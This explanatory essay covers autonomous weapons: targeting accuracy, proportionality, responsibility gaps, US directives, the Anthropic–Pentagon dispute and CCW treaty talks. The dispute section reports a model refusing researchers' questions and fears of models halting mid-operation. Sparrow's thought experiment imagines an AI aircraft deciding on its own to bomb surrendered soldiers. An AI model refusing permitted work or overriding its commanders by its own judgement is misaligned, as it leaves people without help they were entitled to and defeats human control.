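It did so because of a table that sets how much civilian harm is allowed for a target of a given military importance. People rate that importance from 1 to 5, and the allowed harm rises from none at 1 to "high" at 5. The researchers described the table's values as hypothetical. In a real weapon, whoever filled in the table would have decided how much civilian harm to accept in attacking a convoy before anybody knew about the taxi.

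Proportionality is hard to settle in advance. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow lists what the answer depends on, including whether another weapon would do, whether the chance to strike will come again, and what happens if the target escapes. Armies sometimes give human officers fixed casualty limits too, but an officer can notice that a convoy is already retreating and that the limit no longer makes sense. The problem would rarely arise for a weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean, because few civilians are there.

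The governor also depends on the robot's ability to tell a fighter from a civilian, which is what critics doubt most. Arkin listed this among the "daunting problems" still to solve, along with turning the law into rules a computer can apply in real time.

### Raised hands and rifles

Heller thinks critics exaggerate how much judgement the law requires. The law's main categories usually depend on what people visibly do, because soldiers can't read minds. A soldier who privately wants to surrender remains a lawful target until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. Recognising surrender therefore means recognising objects and gestures, which machines may eventually do better than people.

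That is a good answer to the claim that only humans could ever recognise a surrender, but it is weaker evidence that a particular weapon will look for one. A drone trained to find tanks would treat a tank the same way whether its crew was fighting or waving a white shirt from the hatch, unless engineers had also trained it to look for the shirt. And if any white cloth stopped the drone, soldiers would have a reason to carry some into battle. The law forbids them to fake a surrender, but the drone would still have to deal with those who did.

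A civilian with a weapon is a harder case. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A man who picks up a rifle from the road may be joining an ambush, guarding his sheep, or moving the gun away from his children. Sparrow points out that in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour, so detecting every rifle would still not show who was fighting. Heller concedes that some of these cases need human judgement and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns.

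People also mistake armed civilians for fighters, and a machine could follow a stricter rule, such as never attacking a person who hasn't fired. This would spare most armed civilians but let many real fighters escape, so an army would have to accept a military disadvantage.

### Accuracy outside the laboratory

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, traced two of the accuracy figures in Heller's earlier work to company publicity. One company claimed 94.78 percent accuracy in recognising objects, and the other claimed nearly 95 percent for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither figure measures how a moving drone would perform in smoke or against camouflage. Schwarz and Renic add that slight differences between the training data and the battlefield can change what such a system does, and that computer vision still struggles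 to recognise violent actions.

Heller replies that no army can train soldiers for every situation either, and that a machine can practise far more of them because it doesn't eat or sleep. But a thousand drones running the same model may all mistake the same type of school bus for a rocket launcher, while a thousand soldiers will judge a strange vehicle differently and some will get it right. Once somebody discovers the mistake, one update could correct all thousand drones, which no training course can do for soldiers.

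The two sides disagree less about where such weapons might work. Heller would allow one only where it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He thinks machines may soon meet that test in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. Sparrow, who supports a ban, thinks the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics admit in a few restricted settings, but unlikely to hold against infantry in cities for the foreseeable future.

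### Who answers for a wrongful death?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow raised an objection that doesn't depend on error rates. He imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned and has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime.

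Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a killing that a machine chose. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and a machine that learns from experience can act in ways they couldn't predict. The commander sent it into battle but didn't control its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an adult to control but is too young to bear responsibility. He thinks a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death, because that is the least respect owed to the dead, so he concludes that using such machines would be wrong.

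Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that Sparrow's comparison of robots to child soldiers supports holding commanders responsible. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and made them kill, and few people would hesitate to hold its leader, Joseph Kony, responsible. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, and so a general who deploys an incompetent robot is negligent too. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem of who is responsible.

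This reply works for the weapons that exist now. Sparrow himself compared them to artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. His argument applies to machines that form their own aims, which a drone with a list of vehicle types does not do.

Simpson and Müller do find a smaller responsibility gap. If engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anybody being to blame. Similarly, regulators might approve a weapon that kills one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Simpson and Müller accept this only if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would and the risk is as low as the technology allows.

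Proving who was at fault may be harder than saying who should be held responsible in principle, as the conflicting accounts of the Minab strike show.

### Death by algorithm

Some critics would reject autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer, called killing by such weapons "death by algorithm". Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, quoted in a post on the ICRC's blog, similarly object that programming a robot to kill a human treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object". Sharkey (2018) separates such arguments from doubts about whether machines can follow the law, and better technology could answer only the doubts.

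A reply to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons are no different from accepted weapons, such as artillery shells, that can't consider a victim's humanity either. Sparrow admits that the strongest version of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a commander's means of killing, then whether using it shows disrespect depends partly on convention. He thinks convention can still matter a great deal. For example, armies forbid soldiers to mutilate corpses even though the dead feel nothing.

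Heller replies that a ban based on dignity would apply even when it led to more deaths. If machines would kill 50 civilians in a campaign where soldiers would kill 100, the ban would lead to 50 more civilian deaths. Somebody who believes in the dignity argument can accept that, just as many people reject torture even if it would save lives. Data on accuracy cannot settle this disagreement. The dignity argument is also much more persuasive against weapons that target people than against those that target radars or incoming missiles.

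### Twenty mistakes or fifty

Arkin, Heller and most of their critics compare how well a machine and a soldier handle the same situation, but the number of civilians killed also depends on how many strikes there are.

Suppose people choose the targets for 100 strikes and get 20 wrong. If software halves the error rate to 10 percent but the army carries out 500 strikes, it makes 50 mistakes. Halving the error rate reduces the number of mistakes only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

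Even strikes on the right target can kill people nearby. The table uses assumed averages of three civilian deaths for each strike on a wrong target and one for every two strikes on a right target.

| | People choose | Machine with 10% errors | Machine that never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong targets | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Civilians killed at wrong targets | 60 | 150 | 0 |
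| Civilians killed near right targets | 40 | 225 | 250 |
| All civilians killed | 100 | 375 | 250 |

With these invented numbers, a machine that never chose a wrong target would still kill two and a half times as many civilians as people did, because it would make so many more strikes possible. Schwarz and Renic refer to this kind of growth when they describe operators approving up to 80 targets an hour with systems such as Maven.

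An army can strike more often and still kill fewer civilians if each strike is less destructive. Replacing 100 large bombs with 500 small drones, for example, could reduce total deaths if each drone killed far fewer bystanders than a bomb. An army that uses guided drones where it would once have shelled a whole village probably spares civilians, even if it fires more often.

### Would a faster war be a shorter one?

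Supporters can also reply that faster strikes may end a war sooner. In the table, the machine with a 10 percent error rate kills 3.75 times as many civilians as human targeting does. If each column covers a month, a war that would last 12 months with human targeting would have to end in less than about 3.2 months for the machine to kill fewer civilians overall.

Faster targeting could shorten a war if the strikes destroyed the enemy's headquarters and air defences before it could organise. This is less likely if the army runs out of important targets and the software fills the list with minor ones. Israel's software reportedly produced targets far faster than its analysts had, yet the war in Gaza lasted two years. That war alone can't show whether faster targeting shortens wars, since tunnels, hostages and politics also prolonged the fighting.

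Better evidence would be accounts and records from defeated commanders showing that the speed of the strikes made them stop fighting. Researchers would also need to compare civilian deaths over the whole war, including those from hunger and the loss of hospitals, with deaths in similar wars. A drop in strikes after the first weeks would support the claim too. If the strikes continued at the same pace for months, speed alone evidently hadn't ended the war.

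### What the field evidence can't compare

Evidence of harm from machine targeting is growing, but the best-known cases and figures mostly count one side of the comparison.

| Evidence | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A drone that probably chose its own target killed three civilians | How many such drones flew, and how many civilians piloted drones killed on similar attacks |
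| Minab school, February 2026 | At least 157 people died after software recommended a wrongly labelled target | Whether a staff without the software would have caught the error |
| AI-guided drones in Ukraine, 2026 | Successful strikes rose tenfold | The number of attempts, and any harm to civilians |
| Lavender in Gaza, from 2023 | Sources put errors on its lists at about 10 percent | The error rate of lists made by analysts, and how many errors led to strikes |

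The cases also involve different kinds of mistakes (a collision, an outdated label, and errors about who belonged to an armed group), so averaging them would be meaningless. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups cited growing reports of autonomous weapons in testing and use, and warned of unlawful killings. They described risks to civilians but gave no casualty figures.

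Human error rates are just as uncertain. Heller quotes the legal scholar Marta Bo, who objects that AI errors can't be compared with human ones without statistics on human targeting errors. He answers that psychologists have studied decisions under stress and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. But shooting accuracy doesn't show how often soldiers aim at the wrong person.

### A fair test

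A fair test would start on a training range. Soldiers, remote pilots with decision-support software, and autonomous weapons would face the same scenes with the same sensors and rules. The scenes would include surrendering troops, farmers with rifles, ambulances, decoys and bad weather, and the weapons' designers wouldn't see these scenes beforehand. The testers would count both wrongful attacks and missed targets, since a weapon could avoid wrongful attacks by never firing.

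Reliably telling a 20 percent error rate from a 10 percent one would take about 200 decisions from each group, and telling 2 percent from 1 percent would take about 2,300 from each.

To measure the effect of machine targeting in war, an army would have to log every strike and how it chose the target, then let independent investigators examine a random sample without knowing which method chose each target. Tests on a range can't show how an army will use a weapon once it has thousands of them. The investigators would count civilian deaths per strike, per military objective achieved, and per month of war. The count per objective would include any reduction in deaths from using a small drone instead of a barrage, and the monthly count would show whether a faster pace of strikes had cancelled out the benefit of better accuracy.

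The investigators should also look at who died, because total deaths can fall while some people face more danger. Simpson and Müller discuss a case in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11 but raise the risk fivefold, to 1 in 100,000, for a million of those people. A targeting system could likewise make fewer mistakes overall but put farmers at greater risk, if most of its mistakes involved men carrying long tools.

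## What limits have governments, companies and treaties set?

No international rule requires an autonomous weapon to pass a test of this kind before an army uses it. The existing limits come from governments' own rules, suppliers' contracts and treaties, and most last only as long as those they restrain agree to keep them.

### The American directive

The United States has published unusually detailed rules for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's revised Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets conditions on these weapons but forbids none outright. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the directive, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

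Suppose a company offers the Army a drone that patrols a 20-kilometre square and attacks any rocket launcher it recognises. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to confirm that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" and accounts for the risk to people who aren't targets. The drone must also break off or request instructions if it can't finish the attack within the time and area its commander intended. Before the Army fields the drone, a second review covers realistic tests, training, legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if someone finds a fault. If the company later retrains the software to also attack fuel trucks, the drone will probably need both reviews again, because its targets have changed substantially.

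Many weapons don't need these reviews. The directive exempts supervised defences that shoot at objects rather than people, such as Phalanx, and all semi-autonomous weapons, including drones with terminal guidance. It doesn't apply to cyber weapons or mines. Its definition of fielding also excludes exercises and experiments, so soldiers could test the launcher-hunting drone before the second review.

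The deputy defense secretary can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need. Only the four officials who conduct the reviews may request a waiver, and the directive sets no expiry date for waivers. Under a waiver, weapons must still be designed for human judgement, but no senior official has to confirm that they are.

American officials deliberately left the word "appropriate" undefined. According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of human judgement depends on the setting. This flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's gun with seven seconds to fire needs a different rule from a drone that can circle for an hour. But the lack of a fixed definition also makes a violation very hard to prove.

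Nobody has publicly shown that the Pentagon broke the directive, but for years no weapon was reported to have needed the senior review. A spokesperson said in March 2019 that none had yet needed it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that this was still the case. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop that the process had started but the details were secret, so the public doesn't know how many weapons have passed, failed or received a waiver.

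The directive doesn't require a human operator to be in the loop, and it sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This may describe American practice, but it can mislead readers about what the directive requires.

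The offices that support these rules are also understaffed. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished and that the responsible division had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

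The auditors also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage and some weren't weapons, so the survey doesn't show that anyone violated the directive. But the uncertainty about monitoring matters because the directive's second review includes a check that monitoring is in place.

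### An update due on 3 September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum doesn't specify whether the new directive should require more or less human involvement. By early December there was no public sign of a new version.

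Opinions about the memorandum depend largely on how much people trust the administration. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC accused it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, were more favourable. Horowitz found more continuity with President Biden's policy than change, but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that removing people from the kill chain would make it easier to go to war.

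A new version could also widen the definition of a weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, argue that people still apply the directive to the drone or missile, although software elsewhere may soon choose the target and send the drone to it. They want the directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human action. This would close a gap, because when a program on a server picks a bridge and orders a drone to hit it, the drone has not selected the target. But targeting software changes far more often than a missile does, and two senior reviews for every substantial change would be slow. The Pentagon would probably respond by approving very broad uses in advance.

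The draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the review process into law. The Arms Control Association reports that weapons would have to let operators intervene and take manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The Pentagon can now change the review process by rewriting its own directive, but if the bill became law, only Congress could change the requirements in it. The bill was still under negotiation in late November.

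### Britain and China

Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" for real weapons, but it sets no minimum for what the person must do, because ministers decide what the context requires.

China has supported a very narrow ban. In a 2022 paper for the CCW's group of experts, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, involve no human throughout the mission, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things that people didn't expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, adding an off switch would make it acceptable. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so this ban would add almost no new restrictions on China. China promises more in its November 2025 white paper, but it would decide which weapons systems are "relevant".

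### Anthropic's two refusals

A company that supplies AI can set its own limits, and the best-known attempt led to a court case. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy specific to government. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

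Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company's objection to autonomous weapons therefore depends on the technology's current reliability and could lapse if the models improve. Anthropic's restrictions also still allowed Claude to do a lot of military work, including ranking targets in Maven for a person to approve.

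The Pentagon held that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. The Justice Department added that the restrictions could leave commanders unsure how they might use Claude and could disable military systems during an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*. Since no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, "all lawful uses" could include any that the Pentagon approved under its own rules.

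Both the Pentagon and Anthropic had serious arguments. An elected government answers for how it fights a war, and a commander can't pause an attack to discuss a supplier's terms. But the company that built a model may know its failures better than the customer does, and sellers often refuse to supply a product for a use they consider unsafe. If the two couldn't agree, the Pentagon could buy from another company. The lawsuits were about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's decision in March 2026 to go further and designate Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws meant to protect military systems from sabotage and similar threats.

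| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate against Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, the dispute was over a contract term |
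| Position in mid-November | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation stands while Anthropic challenges the ruling |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the Pentagon's decision "illegal and baseless". She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define the risk differently, so the appeals court could reach a different outcome without rejecting her reading of the other law. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the broader definition without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

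Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

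An officer can still type a request that a contract forbids, though the company may complain or sue afterwards, whereas a model trained to refuse the request gives him no answer when he needs it. The majority's fear of models "shutting down unexpectedly" is therefore much more convincing about refusals than about contract terms. But a customer can test for refusals before relying on a model, and a sudden refusal is a danger with any supplier's model, whatever its contract allows.

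On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. The company argued that the ruling would expose American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A month later the challenge was still pending. Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough to control a weapon.

### How much can a supplier prevent?

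The June memorandum makes it harder for other companies to set similar limits. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. It isn't clear whether a clause forbidding autonomous weapons would count as the ability to "prevent use", so a company negotiating a contract would have to assume that it might.

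As of April 2026, there was no public sign of Claude inside an autonomous weapon, so Anthropic's restriction on weapons may never have blocked an actual request. Nguyen and Horowitz report that the Pentagon turned to other vendors. Any vendor that accepts all lawful uses leaves the choice about autonomous weapons to the government. One company's refusal can therefore deny the armed forces its model and perhaps delay a project, but it can't keep people in charge of attacks. Refusals would have much more effect if every company with a capable model refused, or if the company refusing had a far better model than the rest. Even then, they wouldn't affect the small recognition programs in today's attack drones, which don't need a large language model.

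Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits on AI in national security. A law would bind every supplier and agency equally, and no company would lose business by following it.

### A treaty that needs everyone's consent

In October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 member states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an international instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. But the detailed talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

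Before the treaty's Review Conference met in Geneva in November, the CCW's expert group had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted states to use the text to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. More than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots.

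Anews reports that major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Some states argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate. That law applies to every attack, but it doesn't settle how much a person must know about a target before a machine strikes it.

The conference closed early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and must then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

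The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such a treaty, a navy could probably keep its Phalanx guns, and the Harpy drone might remain legal with limits on where and for how long it could search. A drone that picked out infantry by itself would be illegal. The proposal is much narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons and focuses on the cases where mistakes about people are most likely.

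Even if the experts recommend a protocol in 2028, states would still have to adopt it by consensus and then ratify it. The American Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating in October 2027. By the time a protocol could take effect, armies may have bought autonomous weapons and trained units to use them, which would make the weapons harder to give up.

Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. They would get a treaty sooner, but probably without the states that are building most of these weapons. The consensus rule keeps those states in the negotiations but lets them weaken the result. The better route depends on whether a ban would influence states that hadn't signed it, perhaps because allies refused to fight beside them or banks refused to finance their weapons factories.

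The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help one government explain a malfunction before the other retaliates, but it doesn't limit the weapons either may build.

### Mines, lasers and software

Inspectors can't enforce a ban on autonomous weapons if they can't tell which weapons are autonomous. Tan points out that some weapons can now carry out an attack alone, and that only policy keeps a person involved. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target. Switching between these two arrangements may require only a change of software settings.

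The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines that explode when a victim steps on them or touches a wire, but it allows a soldier to set off a charge by command. The American Claymore mine can work either way, depending on whether soldiers attach a tripwire or a hand-operated switch. A drone with optional human approval is much more like the Claymore than like an ordinary buried mine. The treaty worked better for buried mines because a pressure plate has no innocent purpose, and governments could count their stocks and destroy them.

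Blinding lasers are a more hopeful precedent because the CCW itself banned them. In 1995 its members agreed by consensus on a binding protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army is known to have adopted such lasers as a regular weapon, though the protocol has no inspections. But armies gave up little, because they could keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. An army that gave up autonomous targeting might be unable to use its drones whenever an enemy jammed them.

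A threatened country may also leave a ban it has joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia. They had to give six months' notice, so other countries knew about the withdrawals before they took effect. By contrast, an army that removed the human approval step from its drones wouldn't have to tell anyone.

Some forms of autonomy leave physical traces. The Russian drones that Ukrainian investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for reaching an operator, so nobody could have stopped them in flight. A treaty could ban attack drones that can't receive an order to abort, and investigators could check wreckage for violations. But an antenna doesn't prove that a person was watching, because software on a distant server could be sending the orders. Bondar and Mande's point about targeting software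 therefore applies to inspections as well as to the American directive.

Observers could also compare the number of operators with the pace of attacks. If one soldier controls 200 drones that all strike different targets within ten minutes, he has three seconds for each. Unless the soldier approved the target list before launch, an inspector could conclude without reading the code that he isn't judging the targets one at a time.

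Cryptography could let an army keep its targeting records secret while allowing investigators to check later that nobody had altered them. Each day, the army would run its encrypted records through a program that produces a short string of characters, and deposit only that string with a neutral body. The string reveals nothing useful about the records, but changing even one entry would produce a different string. After a disputed strike, investigators could ask for that day's records and check that they still produce the same string. The method would fail if the army falsified the entries when it made them, left out a strike that nobody else had noticed, or refused to open the records.
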